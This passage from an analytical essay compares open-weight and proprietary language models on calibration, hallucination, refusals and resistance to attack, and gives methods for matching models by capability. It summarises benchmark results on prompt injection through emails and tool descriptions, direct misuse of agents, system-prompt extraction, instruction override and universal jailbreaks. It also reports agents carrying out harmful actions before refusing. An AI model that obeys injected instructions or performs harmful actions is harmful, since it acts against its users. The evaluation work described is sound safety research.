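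AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
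|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Always 80% | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 60% | 90% on half, 30% on half | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The Brier score ranks C above B, but it still ranks A first because A is more accurate. AUROC uses only the order of the confidence values, so it doesn't measure calibration. Dividing all of C's confidence values by three would leave its AUROC at 0.81 but make its calibration very poor. A comparison of open-weight and proprietary models therefore needs both calibration error and AUROC, reported alongside accuracy.

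### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Ren and colleagues measured their models' confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the models how confident they were. A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probability of each option. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but developers of proprietary models often don't provide these probabilities.

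To compare both groups, researchers usually ask each model to give its confidence as a percentage. Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for the test discussed below, calculates calibration error from this stated confidence.

Stated confidence and token probability can differ widely. A model might give 55% of its probability to option B, choose it, and then write that it is 95% confident. Further training could change the number it writes without changing how it answers. When a model answers in free text, token probabilities can also understate its confidence, because they apply to a particular wording. A model that is certain the answer is President Kennedy but equally likely to write "JFK" or "John F. Kennedy" gives each name only 50%.

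The weak correlation in the 2024 study therefore may not hold for stated confidence. Comparing token probabilities from open-weight models with stated confidence from proprietary ones could also make a difference between the methods look like a difference between the groups. It is safer to use stated confidence for all the models, and to record token probabilities for the open-weight ones to check how far the two measures diverge.

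### Calibration error on a very hard exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), or HLE, is a set of expert-written questions meant to be hard even for leading models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed it, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

The original results cover eight models on the text-only questions. DeepSeek-R1, then the only open-weight model, had the lowest calibration error, at 73%, while the seven proprietary models had errors of 80% to 89%. R1 was also the second most accurate, with 8.5% of its answers right. These results provide no evidence that open-weight models are worse calibrated.

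A year later, the leading proprietary models had moved ahead. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, for a reason explained below the table.

| Model | Access | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Proprietary | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
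| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Proprietary | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | Open-weight | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Proprietary | 4.5% | 77% | 82% |
| Nova Pro | Proprietary | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

More accurate models tend to have smaller calibration errors. The rank correlation between accuracy and calibration error is −0.81 in this table and −0.83 in the 2025 results. Eight models is a very small sample, but both correlations are much stronger than the one Ren and colleagues found on MMLU.

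The difficulty of the exam probably explains the contrast. If a model always states confidence *s* and has accuracy *a*, its calibration error is the difference between *s* and *a*. On HLE nearly every model is far too confident, so each extra point of accuracy removes about a point of calibration error, even if the model is no better at judging its own answers. On an easier test, some models may be overconfident and others underconfident, so higher accuracy can reduce the error or increase it.

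*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam and compared results on the original and revised versions. On the revised items, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. On the full exam, its accuracy rose by 7.8 points and its calibration error fell by 7 points. In both cases, the same model's calibration error fell by almost as much as its accuracy rose. Much of its apparent overconfidence on the revised items had come from faults in the exam.

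The table's sums of accuracy and calibration error help to separate overconfidence from low accuracy. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its sum, and will be close to it if the model is overconfident by a similar amount throughout. The sums range from 80% to 96%, a much narrower range than the accuracies. If the sums are close to average confidence, the weakest models were about as confident as the strongest.

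The average calibration error is 76% for the three open-weight models and 60% for the five proprietary ones, a raw gap of 16 points. But the open-weight models are also 11 points less accurate on average. If their accuracy rose by 11 points and their confidence stayed the same, the gap would shrink by about 11 points, to between 4 and 5. This remainder could easily come from the choice of models, since the sum of accuracy and calibration error varies by 16 points among the proprietary models alone.

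Open-weight and proprietary models with similar accuracy also show little difference in calibration. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.5 and the proprietary Mistral Medium 3 and Nova Pro all answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors between 77% and 83%. In Scale AI's text-only results from August 2025, the open-weight Kimi-K2-Instruct had 4.7% accuracy and 82% calibration error, while Amazon's proprietary Nova Micro had 4.4% and 84%. Among more accurate models, Kimi K2.5's confidence seems to have been about 10 points too high compared with GPT-5 Pro's, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's seems to have been even higher.

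### Declining to answer

Calibration error doesn't measure how often a model gives people false information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with a model that always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right.

A more direct approach is to let models decline to answer and count how often they answer wrongly rather than decline. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics and gave them no web search or other tools. They told each model that admitting ignorance was better than getting the answer wrong. Another model marked each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

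Jackson and colleagues, who work at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, report three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered incorrectly, when it could have declined or given a partial answer.
- The Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

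The index combines the other two figures:

index = 100 × (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy))

Like the Brier score, the index therefore rises with accuracy even if the model remains just as likely to guess when it doesn't know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, took first place with an index of 13, mainly through high accuracy. Its accuracy was 53%, compared with 39% for xAI's Grok 4. Together, that accuracy and the index of 13 imply a hallucination rate of roughly 85%.

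A model could also get the best possible hallucination rate, zero, by declining every question. Its index would then be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models. No model came close to this (every model attempted at least 42% of the questions), but the possibility means that hallucination rates should always be read alongside accuracy.

#### Size, capability and open weights

Among the open-weight models, accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, as expected of a test of memorised facts, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, scored better on the index than some models of similar or larger size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test.

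General capability did not reliably predict hallucination either. Jackson and colleagues compared their results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten capability tests. The open-weight models MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on capability but had high hallucination rates, while Llama 3.1 405B scored poorly on capability but had a low hallucination rate. Proprietary models varied just as much. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, the lowest of all. Haiku also scored higher than GPT-5 on the paper's own Omniscience Index.

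That result is surprising because Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than any other model in the audit of scholarly references described earlier. The difference in instructions may explain part of the contrast. A request for references pushes a model to produce some, whereas models taking AA-Omniscience are told that not answering is better than being wrong. Whether a model holds back when unsure thus depends partly on its instructions, so researchers need to give open-weight and proprietary models the same ones.

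Developers can change a model's hallucination rate without making the model bigger. The open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking had a negative Omniscience Index in 2025. A later Kimi model, also with a trillion parameters, scored 6, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed mainly to a low hallucination rate. That score is slightly above the 4.8 of the proprietary Claude Opus 4.1, which had led the original 36 models, but below Gemini 3 Pro's 13.

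Google made an even larger change. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of about 85%, while Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision in which Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy. The two models did not answer quite the same questions, but the fall is too large for the revision to be the likely cause.

The most accurate model in the revised test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly and has an index of 46, so it gives a wrong answer to nearly 70% of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon's index is no higher than 46, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. Argon may know less than Fable, or it may decline questions that it could have answered. These two proprietary models near the top of the capability range differ by more than 60 points in hallucination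 rate, far more than any difference the published results suggest between open-weight and proprietary models as groups.

#### What to hold constant for calibration

Some features of AA-Omniscience could still favour one group. The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources. This may lower the accuracy of Chinese models, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. GPT-5 also wrote and filtered the questions, which Jackson and colleagues warn could bias the test with respect to OpenAI's models. Training on the published questions seems to be less of a problem, because the 86 models Artificial Analysis tested at the launch of the revised version did about equally well on public and private questions.

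Models matched on general capability can still differ in factual knowledge. Willison (2026) pointed out that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored within one point of GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, on the Intelligence Index. If factual knowledge still rises with size, Qwen 3.8 knows the answers to far fewer hard factual questions. It would then have a larger calibration error on such questions at the same level of confidence, and a lower Omniscience Index at the same hallucination rate.

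Accuracy on the test's own questions is therefore a better control than a general capability score for both the Omniscience Index and calibration error on a hard test. This control matters least for the hallucination rate, which already excludes the questions a model gets right. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because a more knowledgeable model is left with fewer and probably harder questions on which to admit that it doesn't know.

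## Comparing pairs of models with equal capability

Capability correlations show which trustworthiness gaps a capability difference could explain. A researcher can estimate how much of a gap it does explain by comparing an open-weight model with a proprietary one that is about equally capable. If the two score differently on a trustworthiness test, general capability is probably not the reason. The method assumes little about how trustworthiness changes with capability, but it needs suitable pairs, and until recently there were hardly any.

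### Choosing the pairs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick one capability index and one edition of it.
2. Set a tolerance, which is the largest capability difference allowed within a pair, before looking at any trustworthiness scores.
3. List every pair of open-weight and proprietary models within the tolerance.
4. Test both models with the same prompts, tools, reasoning settings and judge.
5. Report each pair's difference in trustworthiness with its uncertainty, along with the remaining capability difference and the two release dates.

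The matching tolerance limits how much capability can still contribute to a difference in trustworthiness. If a trustworthiness score rises by half a point for each point of capability, then capability can account for at most 1 point of the trustworthiness gap between two models matched to within 2 capability points. That matters little when the observed gap is 10 points, but it could be half of a 2-point gap.

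Setting the tolerance in advance matters because the choice can determine the result. Future of Life Institute (2025) published scores for eight models on AIR-Bench, a safety test from Stanford where 1 is the best score. The four proprietary models averaged 0.74 and the four open-weight ones 0.63, a raw gap of 0.11. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 0.79. Its ECI is 145.8 in Epoch AI's May 2026 edition. The table shows how the comparison changes as the tolerance around that value widens.

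| Tolerance, in ECI points | Proprietary models within it | Their average score | Qwen3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74) | 0.74 | +0.05 |
| 1.5 | The above and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.90) | 0.82 | −0.03 |
| 2 | The above and Grok 4 (0.40) | 0.68 | +0.11 |
| 5 | The above and GPT-5 (0.93) | 0.74 | +0.05 |

None of these tolerances is unreasonable, yet the lead changes sign twice. Someone who saw the scores before choosing a tolerance could pick one that gave the answer they wanted. The result is unstable because proprietary models of equal capability can have very different AIR-Bench scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 are 0.3 points apart on ECI but 0.50 apart on AIR-Bench.

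The example also breaks the rule about settings, because the Future of Life Institute's scores are for the "instruct" version of Qwen3-235B, while the ECI value is for the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers.

### How uncertain a difference is

When two models answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which they disagree affect the difference between them. Suppose a test has 500 harmful requests. Both models refuse 380 of them, only the proprietary model refuses another 60, only the open-weight model refuses another 30, and neither refuses the last 30. The refusal rates are 88% and 82%, a difference of 6 points. Its standard error is:

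standard error = √(*p* + *o* − (*p* − *o*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *p* is the number that only the proprietary model refuses, and *o* is the number that only the open-weight model refuses. In the example, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would widen the margin of error from 3.7 to 4.4 points, which is one reason to use identical prompts.

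That interval only accounts for the choice of prompts, so it would measure the difference between these two models fairly well but reveal very little about open-weight and proprietary models in general. For the general comparison, each pair is one observation. Suppose five separate pairs give proprietary leads of 12, 5, −2, 8 and 3 points. The average is 5.2, but with so few pairs the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 12. Pairs that share a model provide less evidence than separate ones. Qwen3's three comparisons within 2 ECI points are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because an unusual choice in Qwen3's training would affect them all.

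### Where the two groups overlap

Models can be paired only within the range of capability where both open-weight and proprietary models exist. In TrustLLM's sample, the two kinds overlapped so little in capability that a researcher pairing them would have had to discard most of the models.

Closely matched pairs are now easy to find. The open-weight GLM-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both score 149.9 in the May 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scores 149.7. Among newer models, the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026, compared with 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

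Both scores in a pair should come from the same edition. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored 51 at its release, but the August comparison implies 53.

The best proprietary models usually have no open-weight equal to be paired with. Between January and May 2026, the best available model was on average 8 ECI points ahead of the best open-weight one (90% interval 7 to 11). Matching therefore leaves out the proprietary models that many people use most, and finding no difference in trustworthiness between matched models wouldn't show that the excluded models are no more trustworthy than open-weight ones.

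Two models with equal scores can also differ in capability. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the capability gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can make Chinese open-weight models look worse than they are, because testers often rely on outside hosting companies, which may configure the models poorly.

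### Equal capability means different release dates

Open-weight models reach a given capability later than proprietary ones, so two models of equal capability usually differ in age. Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the most capable open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated its capability index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them.

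That is a generous standard. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag can be shorter for single models. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had equalled GPT-5.4's score on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months.

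The age difference probably flatters the open-weight model, which can benefit from newer safety methods and is also more likely to have seen a test's published prompts in its training data. Suppose trustworthiness scores improve by *g* points a month among equally capable models. Then, with *d* as the lead of proprietary models over open-weight ones of the same capability and age, and *b* as the points of trustworthiness for each point of capability:

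proprietary lead in a pair = *d* + *b* × (remaining capability difference) − *g* × (months by which the open-weight model is newer)

If *g* is 1 point per month and the open-weight model is four months newer, equal scores mean that the proprietary model is 4 points ahead after adjusting for release date. The proprietary developer had only older methods to work with, so this adjustment matters to a researcher who wants to know whether developers of open-weight models do less safety work, though not to a buyer.

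Some small proprietary models can be matched to open-weight models on both capability and release date. The open-weight GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, has an ECI of 146.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has nearly the same score (146.7) but is eight months older. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, scores 146.2 and came out five weeks after GLM-5, although OpenAI may put less safety work into a budget model than into a flagship. If GLM-5 does about equally well against both proprietary models, release date is unlikely to be distorting the comparison much.

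### Agents on a shared framework

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents, each combining a model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The agents worked in simulated copies of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, across 14 domains. The paper measured ability as the success rate on 2,806 ordinary tasks. The 1,998 indirect attacks used prompt injection, for example through an email or a tool description. In the 1,878 direct attacks, the user tried to get the agent to do something harmful. Automatic checks of the simulated system's state then showed, for example, whether a payment had gone through.

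| Framework | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 36.2% | 46.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 26.9% | 25.2% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 47.9% | 55.7% |
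| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 28.9% | 17.7% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 38.6% | 35.6% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 83.3% | 59.6% | 41.7% |

#### gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 is much more capable than the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. It completes more than twice as many ordinary tasks, and its ECI is 153.7 compared with 140.8. On OpenAI's framework, gpt-oss-120b looks safer, by 12 points on direct attacks and 18 on indirect ones. However, Chen and colleagues observe that it went along with most attacks but often failed to finish the harmful task.

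The results by domain allow a fairer comparison, because gpt-oss-120b is almost as capable as GPT-5.2 in some domains and has almost no ability in others. Each cell gives gpt-oss-120b's figure first and GPT-5.2's second.

| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom service | 65.0% / 71.8% | 56.0% / 60.7% | 53.1% / 43.3% |
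| Windows | 67.9% / 74.6% | 33.3% / 44.6% | 14.7% / 13.0% |
| File system | 61.7% / 80.0% | 70.0% / 83.6% | 32.8% / 44.3% |
| macOS | 12.0% / 71.6% | 20.0% / 40.4% | 18.3% / 38.8% |

In telecom and Windows, where gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 are within 7 points of each other in ability, indirect attacks succeed more often against gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model. Its 18-point overall advantage therefore seems to come mostly from domains where it can't complete the tasks. The medical domain is an exception, because gpt-oss-120b completes far fewer tasks there than GPT-5.2 but is still more vulnerable to indirect attacks (62.1% compared with 47.2%). Direct attacks are another exception, because gpt-oss-120b keeps a small advantage on them even in telecom and Windows.

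#### The effect of the framework

GPT-5.2 ran on two frameworks, so its results show how much the framework matters. Moving it from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw lowered the success rate of direct attacks by 20 points and of indirect attacks by 11, and reduced its ability by only 2 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the order of actions and refusals plays a part. Agents on the OpenAI and Google frameworks often carried out a harmful action before refusing, perhaps because these frameworks send several tool calls in one batch. OpenClaw and Claude Code make the calls one at a time, which gives the model a chance to stop.

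Comparisons between whole agents are therefore hard to interpret. The agent most vulnerable to indirect attacks was Google's, which is proprietary. Its model, Gemini 3 Pro, ran only on Google's framework, so the results don't show whether the model or the framework was at fault. The agent most vulnerable to direct attacks was DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw, but the next most vulnerable, GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's framework, was within a point of it. When both models ran on OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 was 21 points less vulnerable than DeepSeek.

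#### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its two possible partners

OpenClaw ran three models, so it is the best place to look for a fair pair. By ECI, GPT-5.2 is closer in capability to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (about 149) than GPT-5.5 (158.2) is. GPT-5.5 is closer in age, since OpenAI released it one day before DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while GPT-5.2 is four and a half months older. GPT-5.5 is also slightly closer in ability on DTap's own tasks.

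| Proprietary partner | ECI lead over DeepSeek | DeepSeek newer by | DeepSeek's extra vulnerability to direct attacks | DeepSeek's extra vulnerability to indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | About 4.5 points | 4.5 months | 21.0 points | 6.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | About 9 points | 1 day | 30.7 points | 24.0 points |

DeepSeek is more vulnerable in all four comparisons, but its difference from GPT-5.2 is clearer for direct attacks than for indirect ones. If the 14 domains are treated as a sample of the work an agent might do, the 21-point difference on direct attacks has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 33 points. The 6-point difference on indirect attacks has an interval from about −8 to 20, so it could easily be zero. The difference on indirect attacks also varies widely by domain. In coding, these attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time against DeepSeek and 65.3% against GPT-5.2,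 while in finance the rates were 54.8% and 26.2%.

OpenAI's models also give a rough idea of how much release date could matter. On OpenAI's framework, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 46.7% for GPT-5.2 to 40.0% for GPT-5.4, which came out less than three months later. On OpenClaw, it fell from 35.6% for GPT-5.2 to 17.7% for GPT-5.5, in a little over four months. The rate therefore fell by two to four percentage points a month. Capability rose at the same time, so better safety methods probably explain only part of the drop. Still, at that rate a four-month lag could hide a gap of ten points or more.

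The way Chen and colleagues made the attacks also puts GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage. An automated attacker refined each attack for up to ten rounds until it beat GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's framework, and the team then used the successful attacks on every agent. These attacks probably work better on closely related models such as GPT-5.2 than on a DeepSeek model. This selection and the fact that DeepSeek was the newer model both make DeepSeek look better than it should, so neither is likely to explain the gap in direct attacks. GPT-5.1, with an ECI of 149.7, is closest to DeepSeek in capability, but the two can't be compared fairly because every attack in the test was selected for beating GPT-5.1.

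Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-weight models are easier to misuse directly. Their data support this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for the other open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was less vulnerable to direct attacks than either proprietary model on the same framework. However, gpt-oss-120b's low capability makes its result weak evidence. A difference between one DeepSeek model and two OpenAI models may also reflect how the two companies train their models rather than whether they publish the weights.

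### Two models from one developer

A pair from a single developer avoids part of this problem, because the same company wrote the safety policies, chose the training methods and graded the answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the company's open-weight models with its proprietary o4-mini, and describes gpt-oss-120b as approaching o4-mini in capability. On ECI, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 (90% interval 135.3 to 148.0) and o4-mini scores 146.9 (143.7 to 153.6). The match is therefore only approximate, and any remaining effect of capability should usually favour o4-mini.

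In the table, higher is better except in the row on wrong answers. The first two rows average the categories that OpenAI reports separately.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to disallowed requests in long conversations (11 categories) | 88.2% | 82.6% | 84.8% |
| Safe answers to known jailbreaks (4 categories) | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Not revealing the system's instructions to a user | 83.2% | 99.3% | 88.1% |
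| Following the system's instructions when a user tries to override them | 78.0% | 91.7% | 63.9% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), right answers | 16.8% | 23.4% | 6.7% |
| Questions about people (PersonQA), right answers | 29.8% | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| Questions about people (PersonQA), wrong answers | 49.1% | 36.1% | 53.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous half | 87% | 82% | 79% |
| BBQ, disambiguated half | 90% | 95% | 89% |

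On harmful requests, gpt-oss scores higher than o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories of disallowed content, the same in one and slightly lower on violent crime. Capability can't explain this lead, since o4-mini is the more capable model. OpenAI may have improved its safety training in the months between the two releases. It may also have taken more care with gpt-oss because, as it points out, it can't add protections to an open-weight model or withdraw it after release. The two models' jailbreak scores are too close to 100% to distinguish them.

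The results on factual questions illustrate a capability gap. OpenAI expected its smaller models to know less and make more mistakes. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions, so the 6.6-point difference in right answers has a margin of error of only about 2 points. But the results are more mixed for the hallucination rate defined in the section on calibration, which counts wrong answers only among the questions a model doesn't get right. On SimpleQA, the rate is 94% for gpt-oss-120b and 98% for o4-mini, so the open-weight model is no more likely to guess. On questions about people, it is 70% for gpt-oss-120b and 56% for o4-mini. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain that difference, and neither does size, because the smaller gpt-oss-20b has a rate of 63%.

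On BBQ, the more capable o4-mini does better on the disambiguated half and worse on the ambiguous half, consistent with the correlations Ren and colleagues found. Both models average 88.5% across the two halves.

The models differ most in how well they keep to a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know why its open-weight models do worse here. Capability may contribute to the result for overriding instructions, where gpt-oss-20b is the weakest of the three, but it is a less convincing explanation for revealing the system's instructions, where gpt-oss-20b does better than gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concludes that a company building a product on gpt-oss may find it harder to prevent jailbreaks by adding instructions than OpenAI does with o4-mini, although the company can train the model further, which customers of a proprietary model often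 can't do.

OpenAI's open-weight model therefore does better than its proprietary model of roughly equal capability on disallowed content, about as well on jailbreaks and bias, and worse on factual knowledge and control by instructions. This evidence is limited because OpenAI graded its own models and doesn't give the number of prompts in most categories, so most of the differences have no margin of error. Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3-Max (ECI 144.9) and open-weight Qwen3-235B (ECI 145.8) would make a closer pair, and Alibaba released them only two months apart.

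### GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7

Refusals can differ far more between models from different developers than in the OpenAI pair. In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 tasks in offensive cyber operations and dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it.

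Those refusals leave a hole in the comparison. A cyber benchmark measures capability by how many tasks a model completes, so SaferAI has no full score for Claude to set beside GLM-5.2's. The match in capability has to come from elsewhere, and other evaluators disagree about how close it is:

- Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.
- CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had written itself, so that no model could have trained on it.
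- CAISI rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6.
- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a larger gap on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, than on narrow cyber tasks. On one range GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

GLM-5.2 is therefore probably somewhat less capable than Opus 4.7, but the difference in refusals is much too large to be explained by capability. A model doesn't need to be at the frontier to refuse harmful requests. Even gpt-oss-20b gives safe answers to about 97% of OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, and Llama 2 was refusing most of TrustLLM's in 2023. A much more likely cause is how the developers trained and deployed the two models.

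CAISI's results are similar for refusals but not for every dimension. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

Here too, the result depends on which proprietary model is chosen for the pair. The Next Web also reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that unlock many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's model is unusually strict, and a comparison of GLM-5.2 with Grok 4.5 might well have found a smaller gap. Some of Claude's refusals may also have come from filters that Anthropic runs around the model, which a later section covers.

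## Estimating the gap by regression

Matching uses only the models that have a close partner in the other group. A regression can use every model with a capability score and a trustworthiness score, by fitting one equation to all of them:

trust score = *a* + *b* × capability + *g* × proprietary + error

Here "proprietary" is 1 for a proprietary model and 0 for an open-weight one, *a* is a constant, and *b* is the number of trust points associated with each point of capability. The adjusted gap is *g*, written as *d* in the first section's formula for the raw gap. If open release also lowers capability, *g* leaves out the effect on trust that comes through lower capability.

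### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has these eight models:

| Group | Capability | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 30, 40, 50, 60 (average 45) | 38, 44, 50, 56 (average 47) |
| Proprietary | 50, 60, 70, 80 (average 65) | 54, 60, 66, 72 (average 63) |

Each trust score is calculated as 20 + 0.6 × capability, plus 4 if the model is proprietary. The raw gap is 16 points. The proprietary models are 20 points more capable on average, which explains 0.6 × 20 = 12 of those points and leaves 4.

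A real researcher doesn't know the rule and has to estimate *b* and *g* from the scores, usually by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. In this equation, the estimate of *b* depends only on how trust changes with capability inside each group. The adjusted gap then follows:

adjusted gap = raw gap − *b* × difference in average capability

An error in *b* therefore goes straight into the gap. In the example, each 0.1 by which *b* is too low adds 2 points.

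Fitting trust on capability alone and then comparing the two groups' average errors underestimates the gap, even with perfect data. Without a term for access, the slope rises to 0.69 because it absorbs part of the proprietary advantage, and the estimated gap is only 2.2 points.

### Errors in the capability score

Random errors in the capability score flatten the slope. Models that score high partly by luck have lower trust scores than their measured capability would predict, and unlucky models have higher ones.

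If noise shrinks the fitted slope in the example from 0.6 to 0.42, capability seems to explain only 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 points of the raw gap. The adjusted gap then appears to be 7.6 points, almost double its true size. A researcher who reported it as "controlled for capability" would be leaving 3.6 points of the capability gap in the estimate. In general:

apparent adjusted gap = *g* + (1 − *λ*) × *b* × difference in average capability

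Here *λ* is the reliability of the capability score within each group, 0.7 in this case. It is lower than the reliability across all the models because models in the same group differ less from each other. In the example, errors with a standard deviation of about 7 points would give a reliability of 0.81 across both groups but only 0.70 within them. A reliability figure from a whole leaderboard therefore overstates how well the regression controls for capability.

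On a dimension that gets worse with capability, *b* is negative, so the same noise makes proprietary models look less trustworthy than they are. Noise in the trust score is less harmful because it widens the interval around the gap but doesn't bias the estimate.

The remedy is to divide the fitted slope by *λ* before calculating the gap. If *λ* is unknown, a researcher can report the gap for several plausible values:

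| Assumed reliability within groups | Corrected slope | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no error) | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 4.0 |

Another option is to measure capability with two separate sets of tests. If their errors are unrelated, dividing the within-group covariance of trust and the second score by the within-group covariance of the two capability scores gives an estimate of *b*. Noise in the capability scores doesn't shrink this estimate toward zero.

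Measuring capability more carefully also helps. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. For the capability control in their main analysis, they gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions rather than relying on scores published by developers. They warn that errors in this measure can weaken their adjusted results, and that it covers knowledge but not planning or tool use.

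### Capabilities found in only one group

In the invented example, only the capabilities 50 and 60 occur in both groups. Outside this overlap, the regression assumes that trust keeps rising in a straight line.

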